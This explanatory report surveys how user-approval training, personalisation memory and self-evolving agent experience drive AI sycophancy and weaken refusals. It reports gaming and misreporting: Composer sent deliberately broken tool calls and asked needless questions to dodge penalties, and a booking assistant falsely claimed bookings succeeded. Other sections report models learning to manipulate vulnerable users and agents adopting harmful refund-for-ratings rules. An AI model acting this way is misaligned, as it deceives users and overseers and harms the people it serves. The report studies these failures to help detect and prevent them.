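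The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so a fault lasting a few days reached many people.

In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a launch over behaviour problems, even when A/B tests look good and the evidence is only qualitative.

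### What a thumbs-up measures

Meta had similar trouble with approval signals. Nie and colleagues describe 15 versions of its character chatbots, eight of them released to the public on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The goal was engagement, meaning how many people used the characters and how much they used them. Most of the reward came from trained annotators' preferences, and the team also built models that predicted users' reactions.

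Meta concluded that its models for predicting users' reactions, including thumbs-ups, were unsuitable as a direct training target. Users often skipped the button when the chatbot asked a clarifying question and pressed it after the final answer, so the predictor favoured long answers over clarifying questions. Users also tended to press it at the end of a conversation, amid thanks and good wishes, so the predictor learned to score flattery highly. Some activities drew more thumbs-ups than others, so the predictor could base its score on the activity instead of the answer's quality. Meta kept the signal only to help choose training examples.

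Training for its twelfth version pushed too hard on the reward model, which is a risk with any reward model. On users' conversations, the reward model scored the new version's answers higher than the old one's 70.7% of the time, against 50% to 65% for successful versions. On internal conversations, the figure was 43.7%. In a seven-day A/B test, the number of people engaging hardly changed, but the depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. Meta now treats a rate above 65% as a warning.

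Seven of the eight public versions increased engagement, and the share of harmless requests that the chatbot refused in users' conversations fell from over 20% to under 5%, a clear benefit to users. But none of the twelve measures that Nie and colleagues plot across versions counts the harmful requests the chatbot answered, so readers cannot tell from the published record whether it also refused fewer of those. Meta did require each version to pass safety tests and adversarial review before release.

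Drift in such a loop can also come from sources other than approval. In one experiment, Meta's team removed all emojis before the reward model scored an answer, so using them could not raise the score. Emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 per answer over 120 training steps. Nie and colleagues trace this to the earlier messages in the training conversations, whose style the model copied and then exaggerated.

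### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor's real-time training of its coding model, Composer, runs the same loop far faster. In each cycle, Jackson and colleagues collect billions of tokens of interactions with the current version, turn users' responses into rewards and adjust all the weights. They then test the new version, including on the company's own CursorBench, and release it if it shows no significant regression. A five-hour cycle keeps the version being trained nearly identical to the one users responded to, which matters because feedback on an old version is a poor guide for training a new one.

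In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the model's edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. Cursor has since moved to Composer 2 and 2.5, which it built on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores. One involved tool calls, the commands it uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls, so they earned neither reward nor penalty. Composer learned to send a deliberately broken call when it was likely to fail at a task. If success earns 1 point, failure loses 1, and a discarded example counts as 0, breaking the call scores better on average whenever the chance of success is below 50%. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures, so a real attempt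 scores at least as well on average. Jackson and colleagues do not explain how they discovered this behavior.

The other evasion was harder to recognise because it looked polite. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it could not lose points for code it had not written, so it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Some such questions are useful, but the reward did not penalise asking too many. The team noticed through monitoring that Composer was editing less and less, and changed the reward to stabilise the rate. At Meta, by contrast, a predictor trained on users' thumbs-ups undervalued clarifying questions. In both cases the error came from how the developer converted reactions into scores.

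The five-hour cycle also makes slow drift hard to see. At full speed, Cursor could release about 34 versions a week. If each lowered the refusal rate for malware requests by 0.05 percentage points from a starting rate of 98%, the rate would fall by 1.7 points in a week and about 7 in a month. Detecting one such drop with 80% power would take roughly 1.2 million prompts per version. Jackson and colleagues do not say whether their tests cover refusals or whether they compare new versions with a fixed reference model.

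### Models that singled out persuadable users

Months before the GPT-4o update, researchers had shown in simulation that training a model on user approval could teach it much worse behavior than flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training, on ratings from users simulated by other language models. After each batch of conversations, they trained the model on the best- and worst-rated ones.

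The experiments used four settings, in which users told a therapy chatbot about harmful urges, asked for help with a booking, asked whether to try something harmful, or raised political questions. Within a few rounds of training, the therapy chatbot encouraged drug use and violence when users wanted encouragement. The booking assistant learned to claim that a booking had succeeded when it had met an error the user could not see.

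Williams and colleagues first had every simulated user give exploitable feedback, then made only 2% of the therapy users exploitable. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving everyone else suitable advice. The exploitable users' background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the effect remained when the researchers removed those hints and left other differences in place.

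Protection is weak even when few users give bad feedback, because training optimizes the answer to each input x separately, and x includes whatever the conversation reveals about the user. As long as the model can distinguish the two groups, good feedback from 98% of users does not offset bad feedback from the other 2%.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change even in the models trained entirely on exploitable users, and they showed no difference from the original model when only 2% of users were exploitable. The tests did not contain the cues that triggered the behaviour. A random sample of real conversations would contain them, but rarely. If 1% of a service's conversations were like therapy and 2% of those involved exploitable users, a reviewer would see about two such cases in 10,000 conversations.

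The remedies also worked poorly. Adding safety examples, up to three quarters of the training data, improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the booking assistant from lying about whether bookings had succeeded. But the assistant learned to talk users out of booking, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination. A therapy model that wrote out its reasoning before responding almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good.

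These results show what the incentive can produce, but they don't measure how often it does so in real services. The researchers chose settings where they expected problems, and they admit that the feedback in the advice setting was unrealistic. The models were small, though the harm also appeared in a 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2.

Later studies have filled some of the gaps. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, found that misalignment also emerged when models competed to win over simulated audiences. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) used real participants in the United States, Britain and India, and measured changes in their beliefs and decisions about public policy, finance and health. It measures separately how often a model tries to manipulate people and how well the attempts work. A developer could compare both measures before and after an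 update, but the study does not test whether training on approval increases either one. Sharma and colleagues found that a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes gave a higher score to the reply more likely to distort a user's judgement, so screening approval through such a model would not reliably catch such replies. None of this work shows a live product learning to target vulnerable users.

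*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes deployment simulation. This method partly addresses the problem of missing cues, because real conversations can include signs of dependence that a standard test leaves out.

### Do real users expose reward hacking?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more opportunities to cheat, since every step between a user's reaction and the reward can contain a flaw. But they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users notice when their work isn't getting done, so each attempt "essentially becomes a bug report".

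This is partly right. Meta's twelfth version earned undeservedly high scores from a reward model and then failed with actual users within a week. Federico Cassano, who leads research on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and tries out tricks in the simulated one. People also know things about their own needs that no simulation contains. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) argues that language models cannot reproduce this information by reading the conversation.

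But the argument fails when users like the result of the cheating. Jackson and colleagues reason that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model. But users may want something that harms them, and the flattering version of GPT-4o did better in A/B tests. Composer's problem was a flaw in Cursor's scoring, and correcting the score solved it because users still wanted working code, as the engineers did. With GPT-4o, users probably rated the flattery highly, so recording their ratings more accurately would not have helped.

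Users helped expose the problem with GPT-4o, but mostly by complaining about particular answers. Developers can learn what went wrong from such complaints, but not from a count of thumbs-ups. Composer's team noticed the model's needless questions because they were monitoring its editing rate separately from the overall reward. A "bug report" therefore requires someone to monitor a measure that the model is not being trained to maximise.

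### Which harms approval reveals

User approval is most useful for detecting harm when the user is the person harmed, notices the harm quickly and dislikes it. The table applies these three conditions to the main cases.

| Harm | When the user notices | Likely effect on approval |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of a harmless request | At once | Falls |
| Code that does not run | Within minutes | Falls |
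| False claim that a booking succeeded | Days later | Rises at first |
| Working code with a security hole | Perhaps never | None, or rises |
| Agreement with a false belief | Often never | Rises |
| Help with an attack on somebody else | At once, and wants it | Rises |

Over-refusal ranks near the top and harmful compliance at the bottom, so a system that learns from approval alone receives many corrections for refusing too much and almost none for refusing too little. This imbalance weakened CodeBot's refusals.

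Ratings from real conversations fit this pattern. Sharma and colleagues looked at conversations with Claude in which harm appeared to have occurred, rather than just being possible. Users rated these conversations well below average when they had acted on Claude's words or judgements in ways they seemed to regret, but above average when they had come to believe something false.

Waiting longer before asking for a rating would help user feedback catch some harms. A traveller who has arrived to find no booking, for example, would no longer give a thumbs-up. Cursor expects feedback to become rarer but clearer as its agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. But users may also see fewer of the steps behind a finished result, and a security hole in finished code may go unnoticed for years. OpenAI's plan to weight long-term satisfaction has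 a similar limit, since a user whose beliefs have changed may stay satisfied (whether that later approval should count is a separate question). Victims of malware are usually not users of the assistant that wrote it, so their reactions never enter the training data.

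## Memories of the user

A chatbot can start to flatter someone without new training, because of what it has stored about that person. OpenAI observed after the GPT-4o episode that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, and in 2026 several research groups measured how often this happens.

### From a conversation to a stored fact

Personalisation memory is a collection of facts about a user that the system feeds back to the model in later conversations. It works in four steps:

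1. A language model reads a conversation and extracts short statements from it, such as "The user is vegetarian".
2. The system stores the statements in a file or database.
3. When the user asks something new, the system retrieves the statements that seem relevant. Many chatbots skip this step and take all of them.
4. The system inserts the statements into the model's context along with the question.

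*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents the model's input as p = [M ‖ q], where M is the stored text, q is the question and ‖ joins the two. Changing M can therefore change the answer to the same q, even if the weights stay the same.

Removing a stored fact can take several steps. OpenAI tells ChatGPT users to delete the saved memory, the chat where they first shared the information, and any copies in the memory summary, uploaded files and connected apps.

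### When a memory should count

Pulipaka and colleagues define memory-induced sycophancy as a failure in which stored beliefs or traits lead the model to defer to the user or reinforce the user's views when the question calls for an objective answer. They treat cross-domain leakage as a separate failure, in which a memory from one part of the user's life affects an answer about an unrelated part.

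Whether a chatbot should use a memory of the user depends on the request. If a user with a peanut allergy asks for a recipe, the chatbot should leave out peanuts. If a user who opposes carbon taxes asks whether they have reduced emissions, the answer should be the same as for anyone else. But the user's opposition should affect the result if they want help writing a letter to a newspaper about the taxes.

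Whether a memory should count depends on the task. *MemAdapter* (Ning, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who is a cardiologist. The chatbot can use more technical language with this user, but it should not recommend the treatment the user prefers when the patient's data favour another. Removing false memories is not enough, because accuracy fell from 96.0% to 77.3% even when the models were tested with only accurate and relevant memories. Every answer that went from right to wrong followed the memory.

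*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four proper ways to treat a memory: ignore it, limit it to the situations it applies to, update it, or use it. The table shows how often DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered correctly with the seven memory systems tested. For comparison, the third column shows its accuracy with no memory (first row) or with the full text of the earlier conversation (other rows).

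| Treatment | Example | Without a memory system | With one (lowest to highest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore, because the question is factual | The user loves a city and asks which city is the capital | 74.3% | 56.3% to 63.4% |
| Ignore, because the evidence contradicts it | The user's favourite laptop has worse specifications than another | 59.7% | 0.7% to 84.3% |
| Constrain | The user likes brief writing, but a team report needs detail | 79.0% | 28.0% to 83.0% |
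| Update | The user has given up a diet | 77.7% | 51.4% to 78.3% |
| Use | The user wants a recommendation that suits their tastes | 60.3% | 35.0% to 58.3% |

Memory systems are built mainly for the task in the last row, but all seven did worse on it than the model did when given the old conversation. The result was the opposite with the much smaller Qwen3-8B, perhaps because a small model has more trouble finding the relevant detail in a long text.

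### How often memory misleads a model

Pulipaka and colleagues built 500 test cases, each with a question and 4 to 16 stored memories. In 200 cases a stored belief or trait could bias an answer that should be objective, and another 200 test for leakage. In the remaining 100, a good answer requires using a memory, so a model can't do well on the whole benchmark by ignoring all the memories.

Across 18 models, the median failure rate was 97.8% on the sycophancy cases, 53% on the leakage cases and 16.5% on the cases that needed a memory. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rates of sycophancy (59%) and leakage (4%), but it failed to make full use of a helpful memory in 23% of cases. Claude Opus 4.5 failed on only 2% of the cases that needed a memory, but on 87.5% of the sycophancy cases.

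These rates are much higher than a typical user would experience, because an automated search repeatedly rewrote the cases to find ones that made models fail, and a case counts as failed if any one of three answers is sycophantic. If all the cases were equally hard, the rate for single answers could be as low as 72% for the median model and 26% for GPT-5.2. Choosing cases for difficulty is hard to reconcile with Pulipaka and colleagues' view that their sycophancy cases come close to the risk in real use. Their evidence that memory contributes to the failures is stronger, because turning memory off substantially reduced them.

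In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) took 598 questions from existing tests of science, medicine and moral judgement. For each question, they generated a conversation in which a user expresses a plausible misconception. They asked five models each question with no context, with the whole conversation, and with the notes that a commercial memory system (Mem0, MemOS or Zep) had extracted from it. They counted an answer as sycophantic only if the model was right with no context and then switched to the user's wrong option.

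On science and medicine questions, GPT-5.2 switched 1.1% of the time with the whole conversation and 2.6% to 3.7% of the time with the memory systems. On moral questions, the rate rose from 5.7% with the whole conversation to between 18.1% and 41.2% with the memory systems. The moral questions have only two options, so any wrong answer is the user's, which may explain part of the difference between the two kinds of questions.

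Both of these benchmarks supply the conversation or the memories, whereas *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent decide what to write down. In one of its 1,600 tasks, a user insists that throwing things away is never right and recommends keeping everything under a method called Sentimental Archiving. The agent saves this as a preference. In a new session, the user asks for a decluttering guide for clients without mentioning the method, but the agent's guide still tells them to catalogue every item.

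Mao and colleagues ran the tasks with 16 models on two agent frameworks, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. They checked three later answers for four failures: siding with the claim, reasoning from it, treating it as fact, and stretching it further. A failure counted if it appeared in any of the three answers. The four failure rates averaged 68.1% when the agent had saved the claim and 35.6% when it had not.

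| Benchmark | What counts as a failure | Rate in the comparison | Rate with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulipaka and colleagues | Any of three answers defers to a stored belief | Substantially lower with memory off | 97.8% (median model) |
| Bensal and colleagues | A right answer changes to the user's wrong one | 5.7% with the whole conversation | 18.1% to 41.2% (GPT-5.2, moral questions) |
| Xiang and colleagues | The answer follows a memory it should ignore | 18.7% with no memory | 32.0% to 42.7% (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, factual questions) |
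| Mao and colleagues | Any of three later answers relies on the user's claim | 35.6% when the agent saved nothing | 68.1% |

All four found that memory makes models follow the user more. The rates are not comparable because the questions and definitions of failure differ so much.

The last comparison is also weaker than it looks, because the agents chose which claims to save and may have saved the ones they found most convincing, which would have influenced later answers anyway. When Mao and colleagues compared runs of the same task, the gap shrank from 32.5 points to 28.4, and within the same model and framework it was 25.3. Most of the effect therefore remains after these checks.

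Benchmark results conflict on whether the full text of an old conversation is safer than extracted notes. Bensal and colleagues found it much safer. In the tests by Xiang and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed the user on 32.7% of factual questions when it had the full dialogue, about as often as with the best memory systems. The assistant's earlier replies may explain some of the difference. When Bensal and colleagues made those replies support the user's misconception, sycophancy on moral questions rose from 6.1% to 15.5% with the full conversation, so a transcript may protect the model only if it contains a correction.

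Newer models fail much less often. On Hermes-Agent, Mao and colleagues measured a failure rate of 70.8% for GPT-5.5 and 15.2% for GPT-6 Sol. But across the newest models from four companies, saving the claim still raised the failure rate from 16.8% to 40.8%.

### How a passing opinion becomes a fact

Much of the damage happens when the system writes the memory. Mem0 reduced each conversation about a moral question to an average of 1.3 statements, mostly recording what the user believed. With Mem0, the rate of later sycophancy was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the user's misconception (43.7%) or criticised it (42.1%). With Zep, which seems to keep more of the assistant's side, the rate was 24.8% after support and 15.7% after criticism. If the user admitted the mistake, the rate with Mem0 fell to 6.9%.

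Bensal and colleagues found that ordinary summaries of the conversation caused far less sycophancy than extracted memories, whatever their length. What a note leaves out therefore seems to matter more than how much it leaves out. Mao and colleagues found that in 38.8% of runs the agent recorded the user's claim with more authority than the user had given it, for instance as a settled fact or a standing procedure. In 25% of runs the note no longer showed that the claim came from the user, so "The user thinks that X" became "X".

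A user's stored beliefs can also correct a model's mistakes. When the user's belief was right and the model's original answer was wrong, memory systems often led the model to the right answer. With Mem0, this happened about 87% of the time on moral questions. A developer who weakens the influence of all memories will lose some of these corrections.

Models also make errors after the memory system has found the relevant memory. These made up 61% to 62% of Qwen3-8B's errors with three of the memory systems that Xiang and colleagues tested. The model had particular trouble when users changed their minds. With Mem0, it chose correctly 53% of the time when the system retrieved only the user's newer preference, and 26% when the system also retrieved the old one. Better search would not solve this problem, because the model has to work out which preference is current.

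### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to retrieve fewer memories. Pulipaka and colleagues tried inserting only those whose text closely resembled the question. At the strictest setting, sycophancy failures fell from 88% to 14% and leakage disappeared, but the models failed on 97% of the cases that needed a memory, up from 20%, which is almost the same as turning memory off. Using a separate model to select relevant memories reduced leakage from 50% to 31% but left sycophancy nearly unchanged, probably because a user's opinion about a subject looks relevant to a question about it.

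Developers can also tell the model to be careful with memories. In tests by Bensal and colleagues, a warning that memories may contain misconceptions lowered sycophancy on moral questions from 41.0% to 26.5% and lowered accuracy on a recall test by only one point. In tests by Xiang and colleagues, a warning helped DeepSeek-V4-Flash when evidence contradicted a memory, but it lowered accuracy on personalised tasks by 13 to 21 points. The two findings are compatible, since a model can recall a fact and still be less likely to use it in a recommendation. Xiang and colleagues also found that asking "Are you sure?" lowered average accuracy with every memory arrangement they tried.

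Changing what the system stores looks more promising. When Bensal and colleagues replaced Mem0's extracted statements with summaries that kept both sides of the conversation, sycophancy on moral questions fell to 12.8% and recall rose from 73.6% to 75.7%. They don't recommend this as a finished product, because the summaries have no way to reconcile new information with old, so contradictions would build up.

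Mao and colleagues firmly told an agent not to save the user's claim. On Hermes-Agent with the MiniMax-M3 model, the share of runs in which it saved the claim fell from 22.8% to 14.2%, and later failures fell from 35.3% to 29.3%. If each saved claim did as much harm as before, less saving explains only about 2 points of the 6-point drop in failures. The instruction probably also led the agent to word the remaining notes more modestly, since the share of runs with an overstated claim fell by about a third.

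Cleaning up afterwards also helped, but how much depended on the method. Taking the claim back in conversation lowered failures on questions in the same domain from 36.3% to 33.6%. Asking the agent to correct or delete the note lowered them to 30.3%, and telling it to treat every note as unverified lowered them to 27.8%. Mao and colleagues leave it to future work to measure how much useful personalisation survives such controls.

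Ning and colleagues instead make the model decide how far each memory should count. Their method has three steps:

1. For each retrieved memory, the model imagines different tasks in which it might come up, and notes what the memory could and could not justify in each.
2. The model compares these notes with the actual request and writes an instruction for how to use the memory.
3. The model answers, and checks that each part of the answer rests on a suitable source.

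With DeepSeek-V4-Flash and five memory systems, this method cut the failure rate on the *PersistBench* sycophancy cases from 76.5–82% to 51–58.5%. The rate of failing to use a helpful memory changed by −3 to +6 points. With the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol, average accuracy on the tasks designed by Xiang and colleagues rose with every memory system, but accuracy on personalised tasks fell with three of the five, by up to 9 points. The method needs several model passes per answer, and more than half of the hard sycophancy cases still fail.

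### When knowing the user makes answers safer

A system that knows nothing about its users can hurt them with advice that would suit most people. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had an AI judge rate its safety with and without a profile of the user. For highly vulnerable users, such as people with several health or money problems at once, the rating of the same advice fell from 5 out of 7 (safe) to 3 (somewhat unsafe) when the judge saw the profile. Adding up to five personal details to the question did not close the gap.

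Wu, Sun and colleagues, in *Personalized Safety in LLMs*, told six models about the user's age, health, emotional state and other circumstances. Across 14,000 scenarios, this raised the average safety score from 2.8 to 4.0 out of 5. The increase overstates the gain in safety, because the score also rewards empathy and tailoring the answer to the user, and a model can hardly tailor an answer to someone it knows nothing about. They also built a system that asks the user for the most important missing details, which took 2.7 questions on average. Asking is an alternative to remembering details about the user, at least when the user is willing to answer.

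Real conversations show a similar gap. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) analysed the chat histories of 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. An AI judge rated health answers first without any background and then with a profile built from the user's earlier conversations. With the profile, about a quarter of the answers that had seemed low-risk became high-risk. Fitness advice changed most, with the high-risk share rising by 26 to 30 percentage points, because exercise or fasting that suits a healthy adult can be dangerous for someone with an ulcer or an eating disorder. Conversations with users aged 36 and over were 1.46 times as likely to become high-risk as those with users aged 18 to 25, which the researchers attribute to the illnesses and medicines older users had mentioned.

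These are an AI judge's estimates of risk, not records of injuries, and the analysis covers only users who had revealed something about their health. Still, in the high-risk cases Roy Chowdhury and Garimella examined, the user had usually disclosed the relevant fact in the same conversation or an earlier one. ChatGPT had adapted its tone and content to the user without adding a warning or a referral. Storing a health condition therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will take it into account.

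Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) describes a traveller whose nurse had suggested four vaccinations. ChatGPT recommended a fifth based on lab results the traveller had uploaded earlier, and the nurse agreed.

Developers have begun to build memory specifically for safety. In May 2026 OpenAI described "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier warning signs. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time, separately from its personalisation memory, and uses them only when they bear on a serious safety concern. This restriction avoids one problem with ordinary memory, where a note about a crisis could affect a restaurant recommendation. NeuronFeed reports that in OpenAI's own tests across several conversations, safe responses improved by 52% in cases of possible harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm, though these figures don't show how many unsafe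 responses remain.

Another option is a separate filter that checks each answer against the user's profile. Such a filter can easily become too cautious and block harmless advice for anyone with a medical history. *MedGuardBench* (2026) reduced this over-flagging on most of the models it tested by making the filter write out a check of each profile item before giving a verdict. The filter has to read sensitive information, so Roy Chowdhury and Garimella suggest profiles that stay on the user's device, expire, or remain under the user's control.

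Personal context can also weaken refusals. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) describes how a user's remembered background can make a harmful request look legitimate. A system that remembers a user as a chemist may be more likely to explain a dangerous synthesis, whether or not the user is one. A developer could let stored facts add warnings but never unlock help the system would otherwise refuse. Real chemists would then need another way to get help with legitimate work, such as the identity checks Anthropic uses for Mythos.

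## Agents that reuse their own experience

Besides facts about its users, an agent can store lessons from its own work, such as which steps fixed a bug or which reply pleased a customer. Reusing these lessons makes the agent more capable but can also make it refuse less often, even if every task it learned from was harmless.

### From one success to a standing rule

A self-evolving agent updates its own memories, skills, workflows or weights from experience. Most such agents follow a loop like this:

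1. The agent works on a task and keeps a record of its actions.
2. It gets feedback, such as a test result or a customer's rating.
3. A language model condenses the record into a short lesson, a procedure or a tool.
4. The agent stores the result, usually because it led to success.
5. On a new task, the agent retrieves the stored items that seem relevant and reads them along with the request.

Feedback shows an agent that an action worked, but not which circumstances made it acceptable. Suppose a service agent has given 50 refunds, all for faulty goods, and all 50 customers were pleased. "Refund faulty goods" and "refund unhappy customers" both fit this record. If the agent adopts the second rule, it will probably please more people and earn better ratings. But it will have dropped the condition that justified the original refunds, even though all 50 were correct.

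In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of 683 papers, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) conclude that success in one task is evidence that a lesson is useful, but not permission to apply it more widely. They present this as one way drift can arise, and don't claim that usefulness and safety always conflict. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* compares work after release to an extra stage of training whose only goal is doing the job well. Developers choose ordinary training data with safety in mind, but nobody chooses an agent's daily work that way. The agent could become less honest as a result, just as people paid by the hour can become less honest about their hours.

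### Refusals before and after practice

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, introduced the term misevolution for self-evolution that goes wrong in unintended ways. One of their experiments used SE-Agent, a coding agent that distils strategies from its past attempts. The agent ran on the large open-weight model Qwen3-Coder-480B and practised for three rounds on 50 ordinary software problems. The researchers then sent the model 160 requests for malicious code, with and without the stored strategies.

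Without the strategies, the model refused 99.4% of the requests and wrote successful attack code for 0.6%. With the strategies and the same weights, it refused 54.4% and succeeded on 20.6%. The other 25% of responses were neither refusals nor successes, and probably included incomplete or irrelevant code.

The stored strategies may not explain the whole drop. Only the prompt with the strategies told the model to use them to help it "complete the current task", which itself encourages compliance. Testing the same instruction with irrelevant memories would have separated the two effects.

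Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, let seven models practise on harmless web or household tasks and then gave them harmful ones. All seven carried out more harmful tasks after practice, on all three safety benchmarks. On one benchmark for web agents, GPT-4o's rate rose from 37% to 51% when it kept adding experience as it worked, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 17% to 22%. To test whether the longer prompt caused the increase, the researchers replaced the experience with extra instructions of the same length. The rates were then 38% for GPT-4o and 17% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rules out prompt length as the explanation.

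Zhao and colleagues then examined cases in which experience had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. On the web benchmark, most involved stored steps that encouraged the agent to proceed. In other cases, the memory had mainly corrected the format of the agent's output, so the agent could complete a harmful task it had previously failed. This correction was the main cause in 39% of Claude's cases on the household benchmark. The formatting cases look more like a gain in capability than a weaker tendency to refuse, and a developer would need a different remedy for them.

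Agents rarely have reason to refuse harmless tasks, so a memory built from such tasks contains many examples of acting and few of refusing. Retrieving more of these examples made GPT-4o less safe. Adding past refusals to the memory reduced the harm, but the agents also refused more harmless tasks.

### The collapse at round 60

An agent can also learn from stored experience to pursue good ratings even when doing so harms the people it serves. Shao and colleagues tested seven models on 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case supplied three past successes, three past failures and a new request. In more than 60% of cases, leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, repeated the action that had succeeded before, against the interests of the user or the business. No model did so without the memories. In one case, a medical agent reassured a user who had been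 shot and suggested deep breathing.

The researchers had written those memories by hand. In a longer run, they let a customer-service agent based on Qwen2.5-72B build its own memory over 100 rounds with simulated customers, and tested it on ten requests every ten rounds. Its behaviour stayed safe for 50 rounds but became much less safe at round 60. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and then adopted a rule that linked refunds to good ratings.

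When Shao and colleagues had models retrain their own weights on problems the models had generated, safety declined gradually instead. A developer might spot a gradual decline early, but the first 50 rounds of the refund experiment showed no trend to extrapolate.

A single run doesn't show how often such collapses happen, and the simulated feedback may be harsher than real feedback. Under the rater prompt that Shao and colleagues publish, a sales agent gets high marks only if it lies about the product. Their results are good evidence of what an agent can learn when ratings reward the wrong behaviour, but not of how often real ratings do so.

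### Tools and workflows

A tool that an agent writes can be safe for one task and unsafe for the next. Shao and colleagues gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks. In one pair, the agent wrote a tool to unpack an archive, then had to unpack a second archive that might contain a file path leading outside the chosen folder. Unpacking such an archive carelessly can overwrite part of the system. On average, the models handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases. Sometimes the tool was flawed, and sometimes the agent left out a check when using a sound tool.

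In another case, an agent built a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer data, then reused it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postcodes, which can be enough to identify a patient.

Agents can also adopt tools written by others. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and tested six models on them. Even the model that refused most often rejected only 7.3% of the copies.

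A workflow, meaning the order in which an agent calls its models and tools, can weaken refusals too. The researchers used a program called AFlow to find a better workflow for ordinary coding problems. After 20 rounds of optimisation, the system's refusal rate for malicious requests had fallen from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new workflow, which looked safe, produced three drafts and combined them into a final answer. The combining step tended to favour detailed drafts, and working attack code is more detailed than a harmless mock-up.

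This could happen without any change in the model. If each draft is a refusal 36.3% of the time, and the last step picks any answer over a refusal, the system refuses only when all three drafts are refusals. With independent drafts, that happens 0.363³ of the time, or 4.8%. Drafts from the same model aren't fully independent, so the close match with 5.6% may be partly luck.

### Results on newer models

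*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the memory and tool tests on 11 newer models. The table shows six of them, all from 2025. The memory figures are averages over the four subjects. Lower is better in every column.

| Model | Unsafe without memory | Unsafe with memory | Unsafe with memory and a warning | Unsafe reuse of own tools | Adopted malicious code | Adopted malicious code after a warning |
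|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10% | 62.5% | 32.5% | 24% | 83.7% | 20.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% | 86.2% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 77.5% | 37.5% | 56% | 95.0% | 2.7% |
| Grok 4 | 12.5% | 75% | 57.5% | 48% | 94.4% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 12.5% | 72.5% | 70% | 44% | 94.1% | 64.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 15% | 65% | 65% | 40% | 88.2% | 86.8% |

The effect was largest in customer service, where 10 of the 11 models gave unsafe responses in at least 90% of cases with memory. Nearly all had been safe without it. In sales, every model except Claude failed in 40% to 80% of cases even without memory, so those results partly reflect an existing weakness.

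Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored perfectly on memory, but it reused its own tools unsafely in 40% of cases, and practice made it less safe in the web tests by Zhao and colleagues. Developers therefore can't assume that an agent that resists one kind of bad lesson will resist the others.

Warnings made some models much better at rejecting malicious code from outside, but they usually helped less with the agent's own tools. Claude's rate of unsafe reuse stayed at 40%, and GPT-5.2's fell from 24% to 20%, a difference of one case in 25. Gemini's fell more, from 56% to 16%. Shao and colleagues found that warning SE-Agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%.

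*Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) has a benchmark that tests whether a skill an agent wrote after succeeding at one task is unsafe on a later task. Developers could use it to check newer agents.

### Persistence, authority and scope

Chen and colleagues argue that legitimate information can become unsafe when reuse increases its persistence (how long it lasts), authority (what it may decide) or scope (which people and tasks it affects). Their example is the instruction "for this user, choose the fastest option even if it costs more." Suppose a user says this to a travel agent's AI system while rushing to a funeral. The table shows how the system then reuses the instruction.

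| Where the system keeps it | Persistence | Authority | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working note | Until the trip is booked | Helps choose one ticket | One trip |
| Preference memory | Across sessions | Advises on later choices | All of this user's trips |
| Booking skill | Until someone edits the skill | Sets a step to follow | Everyone whose bookings use the skill |
| Payment template | Until someone edits the template | Decides what the system buys | Every purchase made with the template |

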